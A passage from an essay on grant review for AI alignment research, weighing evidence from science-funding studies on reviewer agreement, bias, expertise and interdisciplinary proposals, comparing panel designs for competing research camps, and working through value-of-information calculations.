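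Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so it also matters whether the proposals they like turn out well. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined this in 2015, using 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) led on average to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents.

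The analysis controlled for each applicant's earlier publications, past grants, experience and university, so the reviewers had seen something that a CV does not show. They were best at spotting exceptional work. A score 10 points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The reviewers showed no such skill at screening out work that hardly anyone would cite.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant is drawn at random from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant will have the better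 score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants in the top two percentiles clearly earned more citations than the rest. Among the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

Both analyses can be right. Li and Agha included many grants with poor scores, and it is easier to tell a good proposal from a poor one than from another good one. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers can recognise the top 2% and the weak proposals but cannot rank those in between, where most agencies set their funding cutoff. It also offers an explanation for the top 2% that gives reviewers less credit, which is that fame may earn scientists both good scores and citations. Li and Agha's adjustments make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

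The two papers also address different questions. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each additional percentile point lowers the expected count by about 9.6 citations on average, so a grant scored 5 can expect 96 more citations than one scored 15. But citation counts vary widely between grants, with a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's sample. An average difference of 96 benefits an agency that makes thousands of grants, but it is little help in choosing between two, and alignment funders often make a few large grants. Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and leave the choice among them to programme priorities or a lottery.

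In machine learning, the committees in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment were similarly good at identifying poor papers but bad at picking out the best. Seven years later, the organisers found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers, though they did find one among the rejected papers that had since appeared elsewhere.

About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's paper had percentiles worse than 50, and NIH staff had funded them anyway. These grants did better than their scores predicted, so the staff seem to have overruled the panels wisely. But they made such exceptions rarely, presumably when they had an unusually strong reason, so the grants' success is weak evidence for a system like Coefficient Giving's, where staff usually decide using their own judgement.

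### Is it better to know the work or to be impartial?

Barring people from judging work close to their own is one way to prevent favouritism, but Li (2017) warns that impartial reviewers may choose worse projects. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* estimates the effect of such a bar at the NIH. Applications that cited members of the review committee were more likely to win, as one would expect if reviewers favour their own area. But the committee's decisions about those applications also tracked the quality of the later research more closely. Reviewers were both more biased and better informed about work near their own, and the benefit of the information slightly outweighed the harm from the bias.

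Suppose, for example, that a funder can pay for two of three proposals, one for a monitor and two for theory. An outsider can judge the monitor proposal but can't tell which theory proposal is better. A theorist can judge all three but gives extra points to anything theoretical.

| | True value | Outsider's score | Theorist's score, mild bias | Theorist's score, strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
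| Good theory proposal | 8 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Poor theory proposal | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Monitor | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Value of the two funded** | **15 at best** | **13 on average** | **15** | **12** |

The outsider funds the monitor and then has to pick between the theory proposals at random. The mildly biased theorist makes the best possible choice. The strongly biased theorist funds a poor theory proposal instead of a good monitor and does worse than the outsider.

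Even the strongly biased theorist ranks the two theory proposals correctly. Bias mainly distorts comparisons between approaches, and a reviewer's knowledge is most useful for comparing proposals within the same approach. A funder can therefore let each camp rank its own proposals and use another method to divide funding between camps. This works less well for a camp with factions, such as interpretability.

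Li found that reviewers' expertise only slightly outweighed their bias at the NIH, and this may not hold in alignment. Alignment reviewers and applicants may work for groups that compete for money from the same dominant funder, so the bias could easily be larger.

Other evidence on evaluators' closeness to a proposal points the opposite way. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals, about six pages on average, for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 accomplished medical researchers scored 15 randomly chosen proposals, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them. The team measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's standard medical keywords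 with those on the evaluator's own papers.

Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point out of ten lower than those whose work was most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults. They found little sign of rivalry, since evaluators were no harsher on close proposals that were also novel, which would threaten a competitor most.

The NIH committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications together, while Boudreau's evaluators worked alone and didn't know who the applicants were. These differences may explain why the NIH committees favoured work close to their own and Boudreau's evaluators marked it down. Alignment review is probably more like the NIH's, because the field is so small that reviewers could often guess who wrote an anonymous proposal.

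Still, the experiment shows how comparing scores across approaches can mislead a funder. If theorists review the theory proposals while generalists review the monitoring proposals, the theory proposals could score a point lower just because their reviewers understood them better. Every proposal needs a similar mix of close and distant reviewers. The mix also affects the ranking. When Boudreau and colleagues used the closest evaluator's score instead of the average of all the evaluators, proposals moved by an average of 32 places out of 150.

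Reviewers also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised the score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored badly, and the effect was about as large as that of closeness. Distant evaluators penalized high novelty no less than close ones did. This is a worry for alignment, where funders say they want new ideas, but the experiment could not show that reviewers were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues accept that highly novel proposals might turn out worse on average as research. If reviewers do undervalue them, adding more reviewers of the same kind will not help, because averaging scores reduces random errors but not shared ones.

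### People who never apply

Reviewers can choose only from the proposals they receive, and established researchers may affect who submits one. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to life-science fields after 452 eminent scientists died while still active. It compared each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

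After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of this growth came from people who had published little or nothing there before. They worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on different earlier research. Their output grew most among the most cited papers, with about 38% more in the top 1% by citations.

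Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals, so the stars had not kept outsiders away by rejecting them. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Some barriers remained after a star died, since fewer newcomers seemed to enter fields where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, but this evidence is only suggestive.

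So a funder could find no bias in its reviewers' scores and still be missing good proposals. In alignment, a mathematician with an unusual idea about interpretability may see who advises the funders, or which research areas have stars beside them, and decide not to write a proposal. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently, and alignment is younger than medicine and depends more on a few funders. But a funder can easily check how many of its applicants are new to the approach they propose to work on. If hardly any are, better reviewing will not bring in the missing proposals.

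### Citations are one camp's standard too

Li and Agha, Fang and colleagues, and Li all judge research mainly by how often other scientists cited the resulting papers. Li and Agha say they would rather have measured health and survival. People in medicine agree that these are the outcomes that matter, even if they are hard to trace back to a grant, but alignment researchers disagree about which outcomes matter.

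Citation counts favour large camps and don't show whether a result made anyone safer. If one in ten members of a camp cites each important result once, equally good results will get 50 citations in a camp of 500 and two in a camp of 20. Patents are a worse measure, because they favour methods that a company can sell, and patent offices generally refuse abstract mathematics.

This matters most for Li's conclusion about expertise. To separate information from bias, she needed a measure of quality independent of the committee, and she used one based on citations. Suppose a panel of oversight researchers favours oversight proposals. The grants lead to papers, other oversight researchers cite them, and the panel appears to have chosen well. A theorist would say that the panel and the researchers citing the work share the same taste. Citations cannot show whether the theorist or the panel is right,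 so what looks like better information may partly be a shared bias.

The studies of agreement avoid this problem because they compare reviewers with one another, not with later citations. Boudreau and colleagues also avoided it by assigning evaluators at random, so they did not need to know which proposals were truly good. These findings are therefore a better guide for an alignment funder, although the reviewers in nearly all these studies came from a single discipline or neighbouring ones. Reviewers from different alignment camps might well agree less, and those from the same camp might agree more. But Hesselberg and colleagues point out that very high agreement can mean reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

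An alignment funder could learn more from its own grants than from citation counts. When it makes a grant, it could ask each camp what result would count as a success, then ask again when the work is finished. It would also need to fund a few proposals that its reviewers rejected, because otherwise it wouldn't find out which ones they were wrong to reject.

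## Do panels drawn from several camps choose better?

Reviewers seem most useful when comparing proposals from their own camp, and most biased when comparing their camp's proposals with another's. Bringing several camps into the review might correct this bias. A funder can do that in at least four ways, which differ most in how they treat a proposal that one camp loves and another thinks worthless.

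In a hypothetical case, there is enough money to fund one of two proposals. The first, Proof, would try to prove a guarantee about a training method. Theorists give it 9 out of 10, and oversight researchers give it 2. The second, Bridge, would test whether the theorists' assumptions hold on current models, and both camps give it 6.

### Four ways to involve several camps

On a mixed panel, a few reviewers from different camps score each proposal privately. Then the whole panel meets, discusses the proposal and agrees on one score. Proof's score depends on how the panel settles its disagreement. If the oversight researchers accept that theorists know more about proofs, Proof gets close to 9. If everyone compromises halfway, Proof gets 5.5 and loses to Bridge.

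With separate panels, each camp scores every proposal without hearing the others, and the funder combines the scores. Averaging gives Proof 5.5 and Bridge 6, so Bridge wins without the camps having had a chance to change each other's minds. Research agencies typically decide on a simple average. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from everyone. If the funder instead used each proposal's lowest score, any camp could veto a proposal by scoring it low.

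A funder can also ask the home camp to judge quality, meaning whether the plan is sound and the team can carry it out, and ask reviewers from other camps to judge only relevance, meaning whether success would matter. The theorists' 9 is then the score for quality. The oversight researchers' 2 counts only if they gave it because they would have no use for the proof, not because the mathematics looked strange to them.

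The last option is to give each camp its own panel and a protected budget. The theory panel funds Proof, and the oversight researchers have no say. Bridge may get nothing, because each panel probably has something it likes better. The funder also needs a way for other camps to object to projects they think are harmful, not just useless.

| Design | Proof (9 and 2) | Bridge (6 and 6) | Reviews for 100 proposals |
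|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed panel | Depends on who gives way | Wins if the panel splits the difference | 300 |
| Separate panels, scores averaged | Loses | Wins | 900 |
| Home camp for quality, outsiders for relevance | Wins unless outsiders reject its aim | Needs a home camp first | 500 |
| Separate panels, protected budgets | Wins theory money | Probably loses in both | 300 |

The figures in the last column are based on three camps and on panels that assign three reviewers to each proposal. When the funder divides the questions, the figures include one outsider from each of the other two camps. If only 40 people can review ambitious alignment work, averaging across separate panels would require more than 22 reviews from each of them.

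Dividing the questions causes a particular problem in alignment, where the camps disagree mainly about relevance. An oversight researcher could block all theory by marking it irrelevant. The funder can make this harder by asking how much a team's guarantee would help if the team proved it and it applied to real networks. A sceptic can honestly answer "a great deal" and still think the guarantee is unlikely to apply. The funder can then ask separately how likely it is to apply, and include theorists among the people it asks.

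### Proposals that fall between panels

Most of the evidence is indirect. It concerns how proposals like Bridge, which mix disciplines, fare when funders make no special arrangement for them.

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals that researchers submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants there choose from 1,238 field codes and state what percentage of the project belongs to each. The codes form a tree, with related fields on neighbouring branches. From this tree, Bromham and colleagues calculated a distance d for each proposal, from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even mix of very different ones. Their fitted curve is

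chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

This gives about 20.5% for a single-field proposal and 14.7% for the most mixed.

The gap remained after Bromham and colleagues controlled for the year, the main field, the institution and the number of investigators. Mixing hurt proposals in nearly every field, whereas it would have helped those from the less successful fields if mixed proposals had just averaged their fields' success rates. The researchers could not tell, however, whether reviewers were unfair to mixed proposals or the proposals were worse.

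Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, tried to separate these explanations using 17,835 applications to Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. They considered a funder biased against a kind of team if such teams were less likely to win funding but more likely to succeed once funded. Teams won less often if their members had published in different fields, trained at different institutions or differed widely in how often other scientists cited them. Among projects funded in 2005–2007, those run by diverse teams were generally more likely to succeed, measured by being in the top quarter for citations.

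The result is weaker for a mix of fields, the kind of diversity closest to a mix of camps. Projects did better if other team members had published in fields where the leader had not, but three other measures of the team's range of fields showed no clear effect. Citations are a doubtful measure here too, since a project that spans two fields has two groups of readers who might cite it.

Putting a full professor in charge often cancelled the penalty for diversity, but it didn't clearly change how much diversity helped a project succeed. Reviewers who can't judge an unfamiliar combination may be relying on the leader's reputation. If alignment reviewers do the same, famous researchers will find it easier to work across camps than newcomers will.

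The sociologist Michèle Lamont, whom Banal-Estañol and colleagues quote, says interdisciplinary scholars face "double jeopardy" because they have to satisfy experts and generalists at once. If a proposal must satisfy two groups that judge independently, and has a 40% chance with each, its chance of satisfying both is only 16%.

The Australian figures may understate the problem for alignment, because the codes describe subject matter, while alignment camps differ mainly in what they count as success. Proposals from most camps would share a few codes for computing and mathematics, so the Australian measure would place them close together. At a distance of 0.25, the curve predicts a success rate of 18.9%, only a small drop. But a monitor and a proof about the same model could have similar codes and still appeal to completely different reviewers.

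### Do reviewers defer to other disciplines?

Lamont studied American funding panels for her book *How Professors Think* (2009). According to *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, she found that when a proposal clearly came from one discipline, panel members from other disciplines deferred to the expert in it. A mixed panel that behaves this way is close to home-camp review and would not eliminate Proof.

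Alignment reviewers have less reason to defer to one another because their camps often offer rival solutions to the same problem. Historians and economists seldom do, so a historian can leave economics to the economist. An oversight researcher loses little by letting theorists decide which theory is good, but letting them decide whether theory matters concedes the question the two camps disagree about. Deference also doesn't help reviewers judge Bridge, which has no obvious home discipline.

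Teplitskiy and colleagues tested how reviewers influence each other across disciplines, in a Harvard Medical School competition for short proposals to solve health problems by computation. They had 277 medical-school faculty members score 47 proposals, then showed most of them made-up scores that were above or below their own and attributed at random to other reviewers who were either life scientists in a similar area or data scientists. Reviewers changed their own scores in 47% of cases, nearly always by one point out of eight. Nobody changed a score in a small control group that saw no other scores.

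The other reviewers' discipline made no difference. Reviewers changed their scores 48% of the time when the others seemed to share their discipline and 46% when they did not. This is encouraging for mixed panels, but Teplitskiy and colleagues accept that reviewers may have ignored the discipline labels. The proposals also combined medicine with computing, so both disciplines had an obvious claim to judge them. Some alignment researchers think another camp's programme is a mistake, which medical researchers do not usually think about data science.

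The reviewer's own first score mattered much more. Reviewers lowered 64% of very high scores but raised only 24% of very low ones. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 8 and another gives it 1, and any reviewer who changes a score moves it by one point. On average the 8 falls to 7.36 and the 1 rises to 1.24, so the mean drops from 4.5 to 4.3. The drop is small, but it affects divisive proposals and can matter near a funding cutoff.

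The evidence is less consistent on whether harsh scores also persuade other people more. Among reviewers who had started in the middle of the scale, about half changed their scores, whether the other scores were higher or lower. But in two competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 projects, an overlapping team (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021, *Conservatism Gets Funded?*) found that lower scores moved reviewers more than higher ones did. The business writer Roberto quotes one explanation, that reviewers worry more about backing a bad project than about missing a good one.

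Giving more weight to low scores can be reasonable. A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw should not raise the score just because everyone else missed it, and reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking good ones. This reasoning is weaker when reviewers come from different camps, because a low score may reflect a disagreement about what matters instead of a flaw that others overlooked. A funder can ask anyone who gives a very low score which of the two it reflects.

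Some reviewers also have more influence than others. Even though the experiment was anonymous, women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men. Reviewers with the strongest citation records changed theirs about 24 points less often than others. A junior theorist on a panel with two eminent oversight researchers may therefore represent theory without having much influence. Keeping everyone's first score would at least let the funder see who changed their score.

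Agreement within one panel is also weak evidence of what another would decide, as Pier and colleagues found with mock NIH panels. If a mixed panel agrees to reject Proof, that doesn't mean the camps now agree about it, because a second panel with the same mix of people might agree to fund it.

### Britain's cross-council pilot

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees Britain's research councils, tried mixed panels on a large scale. Under its usual rules, an interdisciplinary applicant has to name a lead council whose area covers at least 51% of the project. In 2023 UKRI launched a £65 million pilot for projects that had no clear lead council, and it funded 68 of them over two rounds. Davé, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme*, describe how the panels chose from full applications:

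1. UKRI recruited about 300 assessors from more than 1,300 applicants and trained them to recognise good interdisciplinary research.
2. It sorted applications by the two main domains they combined, such as social science and engineering. Five broad domains gave ten combinations.
3. Three assessors read each application and sent the applicant one joint set of questions, so that the applicant did not receive three separate disciplinary critiques.
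4. The assessors scored the application from 1 to 10 after reading the reply. The panel then discussed it, and the three agreed on a final score.
5. The panel sorted its applications into bands, so that UKRI could compare them even if some panels marked more harshly.
6. Observers called rovers each watched at least three panels without taking part, and reported differences in how they worked.
7. UKRI funded the top band first, then the next one, in random order when there was too little money for all of it.

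UKRI changed how it assessed the short outlines that came before full applications. In the first round, three assessors scored each outline without meeting, and small groups of panel chairs settled the cases where scores diverged. In the second, UKRI removed the 28% of outlines with consistently low scores, and whole panels discussed the rest. Proof would have reached the discussion if even one of its three assessors had been a theorist. An alignment funder could easily copy this safeguard of removing only outlines with consistently low scores.

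Davé and colleagues conclude that panel discussion appears to allow fairer and more robust decisions than combining separate scores. One of their main reasons is that the scores agreed after discussion were more spread out than the averages of the three original scores, so the panels seemed to distinguish better between applications. But averaging hides disagreement, since an application that three assessors score 9, 6 and 3 gets an average of 6. If panels adopted one assessor's score at random, the final scores would also be more spread out than the averages, even though no one had judged better.

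The comparison between rounds has a similar weakness. When UKRI introduced the discussions, it also replaced two scores with one, improved the training and limited how many outlines each institution could submit, and any of these changes could have helped. UKRI was also one of the three bodies that prepared the evaluation of its own scheme.

The mixed panels still had different success rates, so UKRI's project board promoted some outlines to even them out. Promoted outlines made up 33 of the 175 invited to the next stage in the first round, and 12 of 100 in the second. This added a mild form of protected budget to the mixed panels, because it gave each combination of domains some protection from a harsh panel.

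The boundaries between councils also affected who could benefit. Of the 68 funded projects, 31 combined only sciences, engineering or medicine, and three combined only arts, humanities or social sciences. One likely reason is that applicants had to involve at least two councils, and Britain has five for the sciences but two for the other subjects. A project joining music and linguistics could fall within one council and so not qualify, however far apart the disciplines are. Similarly, an alignment funder that treats interpretability as one camp would overlook projects that join pragmatic interpretability researchers with those who favour ambitious reverse-engineering.

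The technical annexes of UKRI's *Evaluation of the Cross-Research Council Responsive Mode (CRCRM) Pilot Scheme* (2026) report a survey of 650 applicants, in which 45% thought the assessors would treat interdisciplinary research fairly and 28% did not know.

It is too early to say whether the pilot chose good research, because the projects are still running, some possibly until 2028. UKRI will not continue the scheme in its current form, though it is adopting some of the methods elsewhere. An alignment funder would struggle to copy the whole scheme, because it could not recruit anything like 300 qualified assessors.

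The European Research Council uses an arrangement that takes less of reviewers' time and is close to home-camp review. Applicants choose one main panel and can name a second. The main panel can consult members of other panels, but only the main panel ranks the proposal. This gives a project like Bridge some outside expertise, but Bridge still has to compete by the main panel's standards.

### Separate reviewer pools or one community?

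Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals of alignment and want major conferences to give each its own submission track and reviewers. They infer from Roytburg and Miller's citation study of AI safety and AI ethics that separate reviewer pools would probably match real differences in expertise. Roytburg and Miller, however, responded to their findings by suggesting ways to unify the two literatures.

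Jha and colleagues argue that merging the groups would be premature, because a citation study can show that two groups rarely cite each other but not whether their aims conflict. They think researchers should work out the aims first. This objection is fair, but it also weakens the case for separate reviewer pools, because citations don't show who reviews best either. Jha and colleagues also don't want the three ideals they propose to become permanent divisions.

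Evidence from science funding gives some support to separate pools. Reviewers are best at ranking work in their own area, and Lamont's panels often left such judgements to the relevant discipline anyway. A separate pool would also prevent reviewers who reject Proof's purpose from lowering its average score.

Projects that fall between pools would be at a disadvantage. For example, Jha and colleagues themselves propose studying whether reducing hallucination makes models better at deception. That study concerns a conflict between two ideals, so it wouldn't fit well in either pool. The British and Australian studies suggest that mixed work already does worse under ordinary review, and stricter boundaries could add to the disadvantage.

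Bringing the communities together would help such projects only if the reviewers learned to judge them. UKRI thought its assessors needed several training sessions to do this. Many of the outlines they rejected merely applied a tool such as AI to another discipline. Simply adding ethics researchers to a safety panel could produce more double jeopardy, and it would also expose divisive proposals to low scores that reviewers seldom change.

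Jha and colleagues write about conferences, which can accept good papers in every track. When a funder gives a grant to one camp, less is left for the others, and a funder with separate pools would still have to divide the money between them. These pools also wouldn't separate the camps that compete for most alignment grants. Oversight, interpretability and theory researchers mostly share the aim of avoiding a takeover, so Proof could still go to reviewers who think theory is worthless. Finer pools would solve that problem, but each might contain only a handful of people who know one another well.

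For most alignment proposals, the best-supported choice is to let the proposal's own camp judge quality and ask outsiders specific questions about relevance and harm. A trained mixed panel could then use a small protected budget to pay for projects that fall between camps. These recommendations rest on evidence from other fields, and there appears to be no published trial of any of these designs on alignment proposals. Boudreau finds in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that, even for science as a whole, randomised experiments have largely not explored how to combine evaluations.

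A funder could start such a trial in its next round. The Alignment Project, for example, could have sent its 101 shortlisted proposals to two mixed panels and two sets of home-camp panels. Within weeks it would have known how often panels of the same design agreed, and which proposals only one design favoured. The home-camp panels might agree more often just because their members think alike, so agreement alone would not show which design chooses better. To find that out, the funder would also have to support some of the proposals that only one design chose, and check years later how they turned out.

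## What can value-of-information estimates tell a funder?

Replications, tests on new models and trials of review methods all use money that could otherwise fund research. Before paying for one, a funder can estimate its value of information, which is how much the funder expects the result to improve its funding decision. A result that would not change the decision has no value in this sense.

### A test that helps one camp and not another

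Suppose a funder can back one of two approaches. Approach A builds monitors and tests them on current models, and approach B works on theory. How much each achieves depends on whether results on current models carry over to far more capable ones. The payoffs are invented, and both camps accept them:

| | Results carry over | Results do not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Approach A | 10 | 0 |
| Approach B | 4 | 8 |

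The oversight camp gives carry-over a 60% probability. By its estimate, A is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and B is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, so it would fund A.

If it could learn the truth first, it would fund A when results carry over and B when they don't. It would then expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so perfect information is worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2. In general, with approaches a, possible states of the world s, and payoffs V,

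value of perfect information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × V(a, s)

The first term picks the best approach separately for each state. The second picks a single approach for all of them.

Real studies make mistakes. If a test can give several results r, the funder updates its probabilities after each one and then chooses:

value of a test = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s given r) × V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × V(a, s)

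Take a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The oversight camp expects a positive result (that results carry over) with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. After a positive result, it would put 0.48 / 0.56 = 86% on carry-over. The theory camp starts at 5%, and the same arithmetic gives the other two rows:

| Camp and result | Chance of that result | Carry-over afterwards | A is worth | B is worth | Choice |
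|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight, positive | 56% | 86% | 8.57 | 4.57 | A |
| Oversight, negative | 44% | 27% | 2.73 | 6.91 | B |
| Theory, positive | 23% | 17% | 1.74 | 7.30 | B |
| Theory, negative | 77% | 1% | 0.13 | 7.95 | B |

With the test, the oversight camp expects 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 6.91 = 7.84. The test is therefore worth 7.84 − 6 = 1.84 to that camp.

The theory camp would fund B after either test result, so the test is worth nothing to it. Its expected value from B is 0.23 × 7.30 + 0.77 × 7.95 = 7.8 with or without the test. Even perfect information would be worth only 0.3 to this camp.

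The camps agree about the payoffs and the accuracy of the test, so their estimates of the test's value differ only because they start with different probabilities of carry-over. A and B are equally good when that probability is about 57%. An 80% accurate test can change someone's choice only if their starting probability is between 25% and 84%. The oversight camp would get some value from any test that is right more than 53% of the time, but the theory camp would need one that is right more than 96% of the time.

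In practice, the camps would probably also disagree about the test's accuracy, since theorists doubt that tests on existing models are good evidence about far more capable ones. If the test is no better than a coin toss at answering the question that matters, it is worthless whatever the funder's prior beliefs.

A funder who trusts both camps equally would put 32.5% on carry-over and fund B. It is tempting to average the camps' values for the test, 1.84 and 0, and conclude that the test is worth 0.92. But the oversight camp calculated its gain compared with funding A, which this funder was not going to do. The funder should average the camps' estimates of each plan instead:

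| Plan | Oversight camp | Theory camp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund B now | 5.6 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Run the test, fund A if positive and B if negative | 7.84 | 6.52 | 7.18 |

The test is worth 0.48 to the funder. If payoffs shrink in proportion to the money left, the funder could justify spending up to about 7% of its budget on the test. The oversight camp, deciding alone, could justify up to 23%. The theory camp would object to any test, because it expects to lose 1.28 when the funder acts on misleading results. A camp can therefore sincerely oppose an experiment even if it seems to be afraid of the result.

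### Measuring changes in belief

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, uses "value of information" for something else. Its measure is how far a person expects an answer to move a belief, whether or not any decision depends on it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, set out the method. They start with an ultimate question U, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a possible crux C that people can check sooner. The distance between a new probability p and an old one q is

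D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average distance, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

In one example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives about 0.0045. That number is hard to interpret by itself, so they divide it by the value of learning the answer to U directly. The result is about 2%, meaning that Alice expects resolving the crux to remove about 2% of her uncertainty.

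They use logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

Belief-based and decision-based measures can give very different results. By the institute's belief-based measure, the 80% accurate test would remove about 28% of the oversight camp's uncertainty about carry-over and about 20% of the theory camp's. But the theory camp would fund B whatever the result, so the test has no decision value for it. A test that is right only 55% of the time would remove less than 1% of the oversight camp's uncertainty, yet it would be worth 0.14 to that camp, which starts so close to the 57% line that even weak evidence can change its choice.

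An important event can also get a low score. In the institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the median participant in the concerned group thought that an in-principle solution to alignment by 2030 would cut the risk of catastrophe to 2%. The question still scored only 1.51% of the maximum in that group, largely because the median participant gave such a solution a 5% chance. Among the sceptics it scored 0.01%. These scores don't measure how much good a solution would do. Most participants seem to have treated each event as a sign of the kind of world they were in, so someone might worry more after hearing that a government had passed strict AI rules, even if they thought the rules would help.

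Rosenberg and colleagues' second measure, value of discrimination, estimates how much the answer to a question should reduce disagreement between two people. They define the disagreement between probabilities a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a), and subtract the disagreement they expect after the answer from the disagreement now.

For example, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and Bob gives it 1%.

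| | Alice's probability of catastrophe | Bob's | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 1% | 1.28 |
| If AGI arrives | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| If it does not | 60% | 0.4% | about 1.5 |

To weight the last two rows, the method takes the geometric mean of Alice's and Bob's odds of AGI. Here that gives a probability of 50%, so the expected disagreement is a little under 0.77 and the value of discrimination is about 0.52. But neither of them believes the probability is 50%. Alice is almost sure they will soon agree, and Bob is almost sure they will come to disagree slightly more.

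Value of discrimination can help a funder find questions that might bring the camps together, but individual results can push them further apart even when both camps accept the evidence. In the carry-over example, a positive result takes the oversight camp from 60% to 86% and the theory camp from 5% to 17%, which widens the gap from 55 percentage points to about 68. Even if the camps do converge, the budget need not change, so a funder that wants to spend its money better should calculate the decision-based value first.

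### Finding the right questions

Both measures depend on someone having thought of a good question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find such questions. A conditional tree starts with someone's probability for the ultimate question, here whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It then branches on events that might happen first, with a new probability on each branch.

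The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, for about an hour each, asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the person's estimate. Staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then made very quick forecasts on all 75. The team used these forecasts and other ratings to choose a shorter list, and the same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. The team compared the results with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold.

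Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions due to resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

An estimate nine times as large as another can still be small. The best of the popular questions would have removed 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best interview question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be cutting large numbers of people off from things like their money, voting or the internet. It would have removed 3.55%. One strongly positive opinion raised the 3.55% average, and for every question, at least one forecaster expected to learn little or nothing.

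The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The same eight superforecasters helped to filter them before judging them again, while the platform questions were there because they were popular. Nobody had written those to be informative about extinction. All eight also put the risk of extinction below 1%, and a separate group of concerned experts gave very different ratings:

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
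|---|---|---|
| Will there be no aligned AGI by 2070? | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Will AI match human intelligence? (a popular platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Will AI systems be cutting many people off from money, voting or the internet by 2030? | 3.55% | 1.26% |

The experts rated the popular question about human-level intelligence higher than three of the five interview questions for the later period. But only four to six experts rated each question, so these rankings could easily change with a larger group.

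McCaslin and colleagues also had trouble guessing what experts would find informative. For the first filter, five colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for them. On the 2030 questions, the colleagues' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' later ratings. Grantmakers should probably ask theorists what would change their minds, even when they think they already know.

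The larger uncertainty is whether people will update as they predict. Conditional forecasts are hard, and many of the forecasters' first attempts broke the rules of probability. Nobody can check the predicted changes properly until the first questions resolve in 2030. An alignment funder could get feedback much sooner by asking each camp to name results that might arrive within a year.

### What happened in medicine and energy

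Health economists have developed the decision-based measure furthest. They calculate the value of perfect information for one patient and multiply it by the number of patients the decision will affect. The result is the most that further research could be worth. If that is £2 million, a £5 million trial is not worth running.

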